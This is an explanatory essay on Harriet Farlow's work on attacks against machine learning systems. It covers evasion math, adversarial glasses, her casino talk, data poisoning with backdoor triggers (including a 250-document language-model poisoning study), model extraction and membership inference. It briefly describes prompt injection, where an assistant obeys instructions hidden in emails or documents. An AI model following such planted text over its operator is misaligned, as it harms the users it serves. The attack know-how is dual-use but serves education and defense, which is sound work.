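# Harriet Farlow's explanations of attacks on machine learning systems

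## Farlow's audiences and the ideas she starts from

Harriet Farlow is an Australian researcher who explains how people can attack artificial intelligence systems. Her field is adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning models and defenses against them. A machine learning model is a program that learns its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. Organizations use such models to match faces, sort email, read medical scans and answer customers. Somebody who understands how a model learned its rules can sometimes make it misread a photograph, reveal private data or follow a stranger's instructions. Farlow does some research on these attacks herself, but in her public work she mostly explains other people's findings to those outside the field, and she argues that organizations deploying AI underestimate the danger.

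Farlow came to the subject from data science. After a physics degree and some years in consulting and start-ups, she joined the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the American NSA. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow’s AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership*, she worked in three cybersecurity teams there and became acting technical director of the agency's AI Hub. During those years she also began a doctorate in adversarial machine learning at UNSW Canberra. In 2024 she explained on *Threat Vector*, a podcast from the security company Palo Alto Networks, that in this research she builds new attacks on image and language models and uses the results to estimate an organization's risk. In 2023 she founded Mileva Security Labs, which trains and advises organizations on AI security.

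### Whom she talks to

Farlow speaks mostly to people who work in security and know little about machine learning. She told Pandagle (2026), in *Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios*, that she was giving talks on AI security at mainstream security conferences in 2021, often as the only speaker on the subject. She gave her introductory talk, *How to Hack an AI* (2023), at a summit of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and its abstract lists information security professionals as the intended audience. She also gave it at SecTalks Sydney, a meetup for security professionals, promising to explain how models work, why they have weaknesses and how attackers exploit them.

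Farlow spoke to a more technical audience in Las Vegas in August 2024. On the main stage of DEF CON 32, a large hacker conference, she discussed attacks on facial recognition that she had worked on with a Canberra casino. She also spoke on the subject at the nearby BSides conference, in a talk titled *On Your Ocean's 11 Team, I'm the AI Guy (or Girl)* (2024).

Her book, *Practical AI Security* (2026), is more demanding still. No Starch Press presents it as a guide for security practitioners moving into AI and for machine learning engineers who want to know what attackers do. It has 392 pages and comes with more than 30 demonstrations in Python code. Readers can carry out the attacks and defenses themselves in Colab notebooks, which are web pages that run code without any installation. The online library O'Reilly rates the book "Intermediate", which seems fair since it expects readers to run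 code.

Farlow has less material for people with no technical background. Anyone can watch her YouTube channel, HarrietHacks, or listen to *The AI Security Podcast*, which she has hosted with Tania Sadhani since 2024. She gave a short list of points to *AI versus Marshy #33*, a newsletter that explains AI trends to lay readers, and Croft (2024) interviewed her for a Canberra innovation network. Executives and boards are a separate market, which she reaches through workshops and paid speaking. Her agency, Speakers Associates, lists chief information security officers, boards, and risk and audit staff as suitable clients.

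The typical member of Farlow's audience already knows about either attackers or machine learning, and needs to learn about the other. The security analysts have never trained a model, and the engineers have trained plenty but never thought about attackers. Someone new to both subjects needs some vocabulary first.

### Models, parameters and training

Take a toy spam filter. It counts how often the word "free" occurs in an email and how many links the email contains, then computes a score:

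score = 0.8 × (uses of "free") + 0.5 × (links) − 2

If the score is above zero, the filter blocks the email. A message with two uses of "free" and three links scores 1.6 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.1, so it goes to the spam folder.

The filter as a whole is the model, and the numbers 0.8, 0.5 and −2 are its parameters. No programmer chose them. Training did, by a process that starts with arbitrary values, runs the filter on thousands of emails that people have already marked as spam or not spam, measures how wrong the answers are, and nudges each number in whichever direction makes them less wrong. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, xᵢ for an example, yᵢ for its correct answer and L for a measure of error (the "loss"), training looks for the θ that makes the average

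(1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as it can. Running the trained model is a much simpler affair. The parameters stay fixed, a new email x arrives, and the program computes f_θ(x). Engineers call this second stage "inference", an unlucky word, because an inference attack is something else.

A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, does the same thing at a much larger scale. It has billions of parameters, which engineers usually call weights, and it spends most of its training learning to predict the next piece of a text. A report by the research institute RAND on protecting weights from theft describes them as the part of a model that encodes its core abilities, which is why a thief might want them.

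Training makes the average error small on the training examples, but it doesn't guarantee a correct result on an input designed to cause an error. Suppose the spammer writes "fr3e" in place of "free". The email above now scores 0 + 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and lands in the inbox, although any person would read it the same way. The program has no faulty line of code to fix.

Farlow made much the same point to the Australian government in 2023, in a submission written with Julie Banfield, then Mileva's chief technology officer. *The Case for Including AI Security in the 2030 Cyber Security Strategy* attributes these attacks to weaknesses inherent in how deep learning optimizes, which is by nudging parameters as described above. Deep learning is machine learning with many stacked layers of parameters. This explanation fits the spammer's trick well, but is less apt for language models that obey text they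 were only meant to read, because that problem arises from instructions and data arriving in a single stream.

The formula also shows roughly where each of the five attacks Farlow covers acts. An evasion attack changes the input x after training has finished, as the spammer did. A poisoning attack changes the training examples so that training produces parameters the attacker wants. In model extraction, the attacker sends many inputs, collects the answers and builds a copy of f_θ from them. An inference attack also uses the answers, but to learn about the training data, such as whether a certain patient's record was among the xᵢ. Prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's.

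### The attack surface

In security, a system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to enter or influence it. Farlow explains this using her own phone as an example in *AI Threats*, the chapter of her book that No Starch Press offers as a free download.

Someone who wants Farlow's personal information could try to get it through her iPhone in many ways. A thief could steal the phone or tamper with a charging station. On an insecure Wi-Fi or Bluetooth connection, an eavesdropper could intercept her data or install spyware. Each new app adds possible ways in, since it might be fake or have a flaw that leaks session tokens, the temporary keys that save her from typing a password every time. She might tap a malicious link in a text message, though some attacks, called zero-click exploits, work without a tap. If she hasn't updated the operating system, attackers could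 also use its published flaws.

Farlow argues that an AI app adds more than its share of risk. An assistant would take in her speech, photographs and videos, open her files and draw conclusions about her, and a future one might operate her other apps as though it were her. She doesn't measure the added risk, and part of it comes from sweeping permissions that would be a worry in any app. But unlike a file manager, an assistant also gives attackers a way in through ordinary content. An email it reads for her can contain a sentence phrased as an order, which the assistant might follow.

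The chapter moves from the phone to a company's AI system, which Farlow draws twice. In her first diagram, an outsider can reach the model only by sending requests through a web browser. She assigns low trust to the user's side, medium trust to the layer that checks requests and passes them on, and high trust to the model and the company's databases. The second diagram adds the environment where engineers build the model, including the incoming data, third-party software libraries and the file that holds the finished parameters. She warns that such research environments often have looser restrictions and less monitoring than the live system, so a problem introduced there can reach production unnoticed.

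Farlow writes that a company can reasonably assume the data in the high-trust zone is accurate. That assumption is a little doubtful because the zone includes a store of documents that the model consults, and an attacker who gets a document into the store has placed text inside the trusted zone. Farlow seems aware of this, since she lists manipulated retrieval among the threats later in the chapter.

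### Disrupt, deceive, disclose

An attack surface covers where an attack could enter a system, but not what the attack would do. Farlow sorts attacks by their result, using her own 3 D's model. An attacker can disrupt a model, so that it fails to do its job; deceive it, so that it produces a result the attacker chose in advance; or make it disclose confidential information about its training data or its own workings. On the Palo Alto Networks podcast, she said that Mileva had sorted more than 100 techniques into these categories, and that Mileva's product bases its definition of risk on the 3 D's.

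Farlow recalled that a defense official she was teaching said her model of disrupt, deceive and disclose was just like the CIA triad, which delighted her. Most security courses begin with the triad, which consists of confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (the system works when people need it). Farlow thinks the triad lasted because anyone can understand it, and that AI security had plenty of elaborate frameworks but no overarching one as simple. The obvious pairing is disrupt with availability, deceive with integrity and disclose with confidentiality, although she didn't match the terms one by one in that conversation.

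MCSI's *The Attacker Mindset* (2022) had already restated the triad from the attacker's side as "DAD" (disclosure, alteration and denial). Farlow's main change is to replace "alteration" with "deceive", which is an improvement because it better describes evasion attacks. These attacks change only the input, such as what someone holds up to a camera, and leave the system's parameters as they were.

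Her definitions can be applied to the five attacks as follows.

| Attack | Disrupt | Deceive | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A face matcher fails to recognize the wearer of odd glasses | It recognizes the wearer as a chosen other person | Not its usual use |
| Poisoning | The model becomes unreliable across the board | A hidden trigger produces the attacker's answer | Planted examples make the model leak more about other records |
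| Model extraction | Not its usual use | Only indirectly: the copy helps in preparing an evasion attack | The attacker obtains a working copy |
| Inference | Not its usual use | Not its usual use | The attacker learns whose data trained the model |
| Prompt injection | An assistant stops helping its user | It recommends what the attacker wants | It passes on private documents |

Extraction and inference fit in one column. Poisoning and prompt injection fit in all three, so which D applies depends on what the attacker wanted. Lendák and Kiss face the same problem in a university textbook arranged by the CIA triad, where they have to place data poisoning under one heading and choose integrity.

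"Disrupt" also doesn't fully match availability, its counterpart in the triad. A face matcher that fails to recognize a man in odd glasses has been disrupted by Farlow's definition, because it failed at its job. But it is still running and still identifies everyone else correctly, so in the triad's terms the failure affects the integrity of one answer, not the system's availability. The triad also doesn't share Farlow's distinction between causing any wrong result, which she calls disrupting, and causing a chosen wrong result, which she calls deceiving.

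The current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the 2025 edition of its report AI 100-2, avoids much of this by using more criteria to classify attacks. It separates predictive models from generative ones, and describes an attack by the stage of learning when it occurs and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Because method and goal are independent, NIST can discuss prompt injection through outside documents as a threat to availability, to integrity and to privacy in turn. For generative models it adds a fourth goal, "misuse enablement", which means getting around the restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. A jailbreak, a user's attempt to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, belongs there. In the 3 D's it would presumably have to count as deception, even though the user's goal may only be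 to get an answer.

This matters little in a first conversation with an executive, which is what Farlow says the model is good for, but it matters to whoever has to build the defenses, because those depend on the method of attack. Screening the training data may stop a poisoning attack but won't stop a malicious email, even if both would have deceived the model in the same way. For technical readers, Farlow uses another scheme. She starts from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques and case studies, which she admires but considers difficult for newcomers. In the No Starch Press chapter, she regroups its contents by the part of the system at risk, from data and models to the people who run them.

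### Security and safety

Farlow also distinguishes AI security from AI safety throughout her work. In their 2023 submission, she and Banfield defined AI security as the technical and governance work of protecting AI systems from a deliberate adversary. They used AI safety to refer to harm from biased data or poor design. A face matcher that does badly on dark-skinned women because its training set contained few of them has a safety problem, while one that fails because a man put on specially printed glasses has a security problem. They wrote that existing governance frameworks dealt with issues such as fairness and explainability but rarely with attacks.

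Farlow has not kept to that meaning of "safety". In the points she gave Marshy, safety is about misuse. On the Palo Alto Networks podcast, it was mainly about the long term and companies trying to prevent misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers never intended. This second meaning is much closer to what AI safety researchers usually mean, and the 2023 definition leaves it out almost entirely. The difference matters because in a later talk, *Cyber security is a subset of AI security*, she argued that security professionals should put AI security ahead of AI safety. How convincing that is depends a good deal on which meaning of "safety" she is using.

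Her concept of security is more consistent because it always requires an adversary, but the line between security and safety is still unclear in places. A jailbreak is a security matter by her definition because the user is an adversary, yet it can produce output, such as instructions for making a weapon, that developers train models to refuse to give for safety reasons. Similarly, a mislabeled photograph in the training data has the same effect on a model whether a contractor mislabeled it by accident or an attacker did so deliberately. However, an attacker places errors where they will do the most damage, rather than more or less at random as a contractor would.

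## Evasion attacks and the casino talk

Evasion attacks change a model's input but not the model itself. Farlow promised three demonstrations of them for her SecTalks Sydney talk: glasses that fool facial recognition, stickers that disguise objects from image classifiers, and noise that makes speech-to-text software transcribe messages people can't hear.

### The glasses

The glasses come from *Accessorize to a crime* (2016), in which Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade recognition or impersonate someone else. They worked mainly on "white-box" systems, whose parameters they knew, but also showed that similar techniques could work without that knowledge. Their main target was a 39-layer face-recognition neural network, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). A program searched for the frame colors that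 best fooled this network. The researchers then printed the pattern, cut it out and fixed it to an ordinary pair of glasses, as *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes.

In one pair, a white male researcher passed for the actress Milla Jovovich. Boing Boing (2016) put the success rate at 87.87% and reported that the team used about 40 images of each person it imitated. Motherboard reported a 90% success rate against Face++, a commercial system.

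An impostor who needs to pass as one particular person can't count on matching the Jovovich result. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), by the same group, gives an average impersonation rate of only 31% for earlier techniques, against about 70% for a new one. The 2016 frames had also looked odd, and the new technique made the patterns more natural by using a neural network trained on pictures of real glasses.

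The 2016 network is old, but later ones have the same weakness. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes successful real-world attacks that used stickers on glasses or the forehead to fool ArcFace, a newer and much stronger recognition method. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) says the Carnegie Mellon glasses also fooled ArcFace, but the original experiment couldn't have tested it because ArcFace didn't exist yet.

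In 2023, researchers tested glasses against six near-infrared face recognition models. The wearer avoided recognition in about 98% of physical attempts and passed as a chosen person in about 78%. A defense reduced the success rate for impersonation to about 37%, but for avoidance only to about 97%. Avoidance is easier because any misidentification counts as success.

*Face De-Identification* (2026) describes more recent designs, including decorative stickers, patterned face masks and three-dimensional shapes that work from several angles. A success rate against a recognition network doesn't carry over directly to a deployed system, which may have other checks. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* (2026) stresses two of them. Presentation attack detection looks for masks, photographs and other props in front of the camera, so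 it might catch someone whose patterned glasses fool the recognition network. Injection attack detection looks for fake video fed into the system in place of the camera's picture.

### Why a small change is enough

Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss L. An evasion attack does the opposite: it holds θ fixed and adjusts the input x to raise L. The textbook version is the fast gradient sign method, which TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM* credits to Goodfellow and colleagues and describes as one of the first and most popular attacks on neural networks:

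x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and x' the altered image. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the error grows as that pixel gets brighter. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error.

An invented example, not Farlow's, shows how much this can achieve. An image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A simple face matcher multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a score, and reports a match if the score is above zero. Half the weights are +0.02 and half are −0.02. A photograph of the right person scores 1.5, so the matcher reports a match.

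Now the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, which is nothing much. But there are 10,000 of them, and they all push the same way:

10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0

The score drops from 1.5 to −0.5 and the match disappears, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range. A person would probably see the same photograph.

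If each pixel instead went up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically shift by about 0.02, a hundred times less than in the attack. This is why a model can cope well with grainy pictures but fail on one that somebody has altered on purpose. Large inputs are vulnerable because the attack's small changes add up across many pixels. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, the same attack would move the score by only 0.02.

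A deep network is not one long weighted sum. Over small changes, though, it often behaves enough like one for the method to work, and the computer can calculate the gradient with the same machinery it uses in training. To get a chosen wrong answer t, the attacker flips the sign and lowers the error for that answer instead:

x' = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

Printed glasses are harder to design, since the attacker controls only the pixels that the frames cover and the pattern has to survive a printer, a camera and a moving head. For impersonation, Sharif and colleagues looked for a pattern r that minimized

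Σ softmaxloss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over several photographs of the wearer, so the pattern doesn't depend on one pose. The second term penalizes abrupt color changes between neighboring pixels, which a camera tends to blur, and the third penalizes colors the printer can't reproduce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight these two penalties.

The obvious defense is to generate such altered images and train the model on them with the correct labels. *Adversarial Attack Demo*, a teaching page, rates this defense's effectiveness as "High". That seems generous, given that the defense against infrared glasses did little to stop people avoiding recognition. The references for Farlow's DEF CON talk include a more cautious source, a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner on defenses that give "a false sense of security".

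### Stickers and sound

A sticker makes a large change to a small area. In the invented example, a sticker that covers 200 of the 10,000 pixels and changes each by 0.5 in the harmful direction also shifts the score by 200 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.0. Anyone can see the sticker, but it may look like graffiti.

In the standard demonstration, by Eykholt and colleagues, stickers on a stop sign made a model read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Their work is also on Farlow's reference list. The University of Idaho's *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) gives the success rate as 100% in the laboratory and 85% in the field. The same course shows a printed patch that hides its wearer from a person detector. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), by Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, cites researchers who used simple stickers to make Tesla's self-driving system veer off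 the highway, and others who added noise to abnormal X-rays so that a model classified them as normal. Experiments like these show that the navigation errors and misdiagnoses Farlow warns of in both of her casino abstracts are possible, though a hospital attacker would also need some way to alter the X-ray file.

Her audio demonstration works the same way. A recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second of speech, so an attacker has many places to hide small changes. He adjusts the numbers to lower the software's error for the sentence he wants it to transcribe, while trying to keep the result sounding like noise or harmless speech. Farlow doesn't name an experiment in the Sydney abstract. The attack is harder if the sound is played across a room rather than supplied as an audio file, because it has to survive the changes that loudspeakers, echoes and microphones make to the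 numbers.

### The casino talk

In 2024 Farlow took these techniques to a working business. She joked that intelligence agencies had refused to let her play with their biometric systems, so she settled for Canberra's only casino. In her DEF CON abstract, *On Your Ocean's 11 Team, I'm the AI Guy (technically Girl)* (2024), she also gave the serious reason that many large casinos already used AI to watch guests and monitor play, smaller ones were starting to, and only a couple of companies in the world supplied the software.

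If many casinos buy from the same supplier, one weakness could affect all of them. But Farlow writes in the No Starch Press chapter that even subtle differences between models may limit how broadly an exploit applies, and casinos with the same supplier could still have different versions, cameras and lighting.

Farlow told the story twice in one week. For the BSides conference on August 6, she promised to bypass facial recognition, retina scanners and surveillance systems with the casino's cooperation "plus some of my own equipment". Her outline began with the basics of adversarial machine learning, then matched scenes from the film *Ocean's 11* to the security systems in them. It then listed three demonstrations. The first was an attack to evade facial recognition, with a discussion of the technical trade-offs that affect how well it works. The second was an attack on a retina scanner, with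 an explanation of how it differs from the first, and the third applied the earlier methods to voice recognition. She planned to finish by discussing defenses and whether such a heist was feasible.

In the abstract for the DEF CON version, a 45-minute talk on August 9, Farlow gave a different list, writing that she had bypassed the casino's facial recognition, surveillance systems and gameplay monitoring. Speakers Associates also says the attacks on facial recognition and surveillance were run with the casino's cooperation, so the evidence connecting attacks to the casino is strongest for those two. Gameplay monitoring appears only in the DEF CON abstract, and the retina and voice demonstrations appear only in the BSides outline. Farlow probably ran those demonstrations on her own equipment, since she doesn't list either among the casino's systems.

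The word "bypassed" is vague. It could mean that a camera misread Farlow's face in one frame, or that she walked in repeatedly without the system recognizing her. Neither abstract gives a success rate, the number of attempts or the test conditions. The abstracts support the conclusion that she got past some of a real casino's AI systems with the owner's permission, but they don't indicate how often a stranger would succeed.

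The permission matters because an attacker without it may have to do a lot of conventional hacking first. At the same DEF CON, three researchers from the security company HiddenLayer presented an attack on the person detector in a popular family of home security cameras. According to their abstract in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from DEF CON 2024*, they took control of an older camera, worked out how it obtained its models, deciphered a proprietary file format and only then attacked the detector. They also pointed out that an intruder dressed as a giant bush might fool the camera but would alarm the neighbors. Conspicuous glasses have the same problem in a casino, which has staff on the floor as well as cameras.

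Farlow's heist story conveys this well. In the films no single specialist robs the casino, and the only specialist in her title is an "AI guy". Fooling a camera might get somebody through a door, but the crew would still have to open the vault and carry the money out. Farlow admits in the DEF CON abstract that a successful heist is much harder in real life than in the films. The practical lesson for the security professionals in her audience is to treat the model as one component in a chain and to ask what an attacker gains if it fails.

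A banned gambler is probably a bigger worry for casinos than a film thief, because they use facial recognition largely to spot people who shouldn't be there. In Queensland, Australia, Business Queensland's *Using facial recognition technology in licensed venues* explains that a 2025 regulation lets gaming venues use it to detect people who are banned or have excluded themselves. To get back in, a gambler only has to avoid recognition, which is the easier of the two things the glasses can do. He may not even need the glasses. Biometric Update's *Tackling casino security and revenue challenges with facial recognition* describes industry leaders' complaints about false and missed matches with no attacker involved, and mentions public attention to lapses in self-exclusion in Australia.

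### The incidents she cites

Farlow supports her demonstrations with real-world cases in which someone got past a system. Not all of them involve the mechanism used in the glasses, and in some the model made no error.

The closest fit is a test by Palo Alto Networks, which Farlow describes in the No Starch Press chapter. By her account, the company's researchers had a deep learning model that detected the web traffic criminals use to control infected computers. When the researchers removed certain header fields, lines in a web request that the traffic usually doesn't need, the detector let the malicious messages through. As with the spammer's "fr3e", the message still works, but the features the model relies on have changed. The researchers had trained the detector on data similar to the live product's, so the result is strong evidence of a weakness in that kind of model but weaker evidence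 about the product.

The attack on the antivirus program Cylance is also a real evasion case, but Farlow describes it wrongly in the opening of *Practical AI Security*, where she writes that criminals "poisoned" malware classifiers from McAfee and Cylance by manipulating the data submitted to them. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, it was researchers, not criminals, who appended harmless code from an online gaming repository to ransomware, and Cylance classified the result as benign. They did not touch the training data. Farlow's phrase about data "submitted to" the classifier describes evasion better than poisoning. The mistake would matter to a defender, because screening the training data would not have stopped the attack.

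Farlow writes in the same passage that criminals leaked records and stole money from "the Shanghai and California tax departments" by deceiving their facial recognition models. The Shanghai system did handle taxes, but the California fraud was against unemployment benefits. The state's Employment Development Department pays those benefits and also collects payroll taxes, which may explain the error.

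The method is a bigger problem for her example than the agency's name. According to MITRE ATLAS, the man in the California case put photographs of himself in a wig on forged driver's licenses, then wore the same wig for the selfies that the identity check required. The software correctly matched two pictures of the same man, and the check failed because it accepted a forged license. In Shanghai, according to the same catalogue, the fraudsters turned stolen photographs into video and fed it to the system in place of a phone's camera picture. That did deceive the facial recognition, but with a convincing fake of the right face, so the useful defense is injection attack detection rather than a model that resists small perturbations.

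The Lloyds Bank case is similar. In 2023 a Vice journalist tested the bank's Voice ID check by cloning his own voice with ElevenLabs software, and got into his own account. Nobody lost money. In Farlow's audio demonstration, people and software get different messages from the same sound, whereas a good voice clone might well fool a human clerk too. Voice cloning fits her broad definition of deceiving a model, but a bank could defend against it by asking for a second proof of identity, without changing the voice model.

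The South African case is the most serious and the least clear. Farlow writes that in 2020 attackers bypassed AI-powered infrared cameras used to detect poachers in Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park, and that four rhinos died. She doesn't explain how they did it. If poachers deliberately hid their body heat from the cameras, that would have been an evasion attack, even without any mathematics. Her DEF CON references include a news story about a similarly crude evasion, in which US Marines defeated a military robot by hiding under a cardboard box. But poachers could also have walked where no camera pointed, or the detector could have missed them. Because the method is unknown, the rhino case is better evidence that AI surveillance can fail against determined people than that anyone attacked the model.

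## Poisoning, model extraction, inference and prompt injection

Poisoning happens earlier than evasion, while the model is still learning. In the abstract of her Sydney talk, Farlow describes it as poisoning data sets "imperceptibly before training". Her diagram of a company's development pipeline shows several places where someone could do this.

### Poisoning

In the No Starch Press chapter's diagram, an ingestion service collects images from cloud storage and other outside sources and stores them as training data. An engineer loads the images into a notebook, trains a model on them and saves its parameters to a file. A deployment component packages the file with some code, and a web server loads it to answer users' requests.

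Bad data is most likely to enter at the beginning, through outside sources that nobody checks. According to TDWI's *Data Poisoning in AI* (2026), models trained on web pages are particularly exposed, because an attacker only has to control a website, or contribute to one, before a program collects its data. The attacker doesn't need access to the company's computers. Later, an insider could swap the stored images, and a pretrained model that an engineer downloads may already contain something malicious. An attacker could also edit the saved model file, which Farlow counts as a supply chain attack. This changes the model's parameters directly, so checking the training data would not reveal it.

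Farlow warns that attackers can tamper with feature extraction, the step that turns raw data into the numbers a model learns from, but she mislabels this as evasion. If the model learns distorted patterns as a result, the attack is poisoning, and eCampusOntario's *Adversarial Attack Types* classifies it that way. Her explanation of the diagram also omits feedback. As O'Reilly's *Known Security Risks of ML Systems* points out, many systems keep collecting new data and retraining on it, so people who use the finished model can poison the next version.

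The toy spam filter, which blocks any email that scores above zero, shows how poisoning works. Suppose it also counts the word "zephyr", and a spammer gets some spam that contains the word and is labelled as legitimate into the training set. Training can reduce the error on those emails by giving "zephyr" a weight of, say, −3. If the spammer then adds "zephyr" to the email that scored 1.1, its score becomes 1.1 − 3 = −1.9 and it reaches the inbox.

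Security researchers call this a backdoor, and the word that activates it a trigger. The filter still handles ordinary mail properly because such mail hardly ever contains "zephyr", so the usual accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the problem. The filter also needs few examples to learn this rule, because nothing else in the training data contradicts it.

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how few malicious files it takes to poison a language model. Mirjalili (2025) reports in *What is AI poisoning?* that 250 among millions were enough. Each file began with a snippet of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the trigger made all of them produce gibberish. The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much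 text as the smallest, but it took no more malicious files to poison. The attack was unreliable with 100 files.

In the study's largest model, the poison was about 0.00016% of the training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make big models harder to poison. If the average document was 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the word-pieces a language model works with), someone who read 100,000 random documents would have less than a one in ten chance of finding a poisoned one. The study tested only a planted tendency to produce gibberish, and did not show whether so few files would work on a much larger model or for something more harmful.

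Farlow's main example is of criminals who poisoned malware classifiers from McAfee and Cylance. The Cylance attack was evasion, and the McAfee example seems to come from a MITRE ATLAS case study in which McAfee was the investigator, not the victim. According to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a copy of that case study, McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that somebody had submitted many near-identical samples to a virus-sharing platform in a short time.

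The record lists VirusTotal as the target and the attacker as unknown, so "criminals" is a guess. In MITRE's account, the samples were mutated copies of one file, and several security vendors classified them as the ransomware even though many wouldn't run. So this was a real case of poisoning, and probably a better example than Farlow's, because the attacker needed only a public upload page to reach data that many companies learn from.

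Most companies now rent a language model and have no training data to check. In a July 2026 review of Farlow's book, the security practitioner Joe Lopes complained that she writes mainly for teams that train their own models and barely covers how to protect the store of documents that a rented model draws on. A bad document there affects the model only when the model processes it and doesn't alter any parameters, which makes it closer to prompt injection than to training-data poisoning.

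### Model extraction

Farlow writes in the No Starch Press chapter that attackers have reportedly tried to copy large proprietary models. Her diagram suggests that one way is to break into the server administrators use to reach the live system and take the model from there. Unlike this ordinary theft, model extraction requires only answers to queries.

Take a model that uses two features, x₁ and x₂, to estimate the probability p that a loan applicant will default. It is a logistic model, which means that

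ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The attacker doesn't know the bias b or the weights w₁ and w₂, but he can submit any application and see the probability, so he submits three.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ = −2 |

He now has the whole model, apart from rounding error. With 100 features he would need 101 queries, which is still very few. If the service returned only "approve" or "decline", he would have to search for applications near the boundary between the two, which would take many more queries. The defenses listed in AI Security Ops' *Model Extraction Attacks* therefore include limits on outputs, as well as on how fast a customer can send queries.

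This sort of algebra can't recover all of a large language model's parameters, because there are far too many, but it can recover some. Stanford's 2026 lecture *AI security* covers an attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2024 as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model's last step is to multiply an internal list of numbers by a large matrix to get a score for every possible next token. If the list has 2,048 numbers, the scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways, however many prompts the attacker sends. The attacker therefore collects more than 2,048 sets of scores, counts how many are independent, and works out the matrix up to a change of coordinates.

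OpenAI's service showed only the highest scores, but it also let customers raise the score of any token, so the researchers could raise each token into the visible group and read its score. For under $20, they recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, but not the rest of the parameters. According to Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), OpenAI turned off some features in response to attacks like this.

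A competitor may not care about the parameters. He can collect many of the model's answers and train his own model to imitate them, which engineers call distillation. Farlow's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that OpenAI has accused of doing this. She writes that the techniques behind "DeepSeek R2" may have been stolen from OpenAI, and that R2's release in 2025 sent US technology shares down. She means R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. It released no R2 that year.

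Farlow says that nobody has validated the claim, but she introduces the case as a theft and as possible activity by an advanced persistent threat, a term for skilled and often state-backed hackers. That goes well beyond the public evidence. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation, but did not publish them. DeepSeek's researchers later told the referees of their paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although its base model had learned from web pages that included some AI-generated text. If OpenAI is right, DeepSeek used the answers of OpenAI's models without permission, which is different from taking the models themselves.

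In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distill OpenAI's models through disguised routes. The same month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of these (around 1%) to DeepSeek and most of the rest to MiniMax. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they don't measure how much of the Chinese models' ability came from the copied answers. Anthropic nevertheless argued in the same statement that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on advanced chips.

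### Inference attacks

Packt's *Understanding privacy attacks* describes two main kinds of inference attack, membership inference and model inversion. It groups them with extraction because none of the three alters the model.

Farlow's account does not clearly separate model inversion from data theft. In the No Starch Press chapter, she labels a break-in at the administrators' server "model inversion", though inversion needs no break-in. A colleague of hers at Mileva similarly told the APS Academy, which trains Australian public servants, that attackers can exploit every stage from data gathering to deployment to reach sensitive data. An intruder who has reached the stored records can read them without attacking the model. Inference attacks matter because an outsider may learn something from a model even when the records are well protected.

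In membership inference, the attacker already has somebody's record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. If the model learned from patients at an HIV clinic, a yes reveals that the person was a patient there. The simplest method is to submit the record and look at the model's confidence in the correct answer. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the correct answer for a typical record it trained on, and 0.70 for one it has never seen. With the usual measure of error, L = −ln p, the losses are

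−ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 and −ln 0.70 ≈ 0.36

The attacker picks a threshold between them, perhaps 0.1, and guesses "member" whenever the loss is lower.

The gap arises because training adjusts the model to lower its loss only on the training examples. A model with enough parameters can do this by learning the quirks of individual records as well as general patterns. Only the general patterns help with new patients, so the model is overconfident about patients in its training data. Patients with unusual records are the most exposed, because the model can't handle their records correctly using general patterns.

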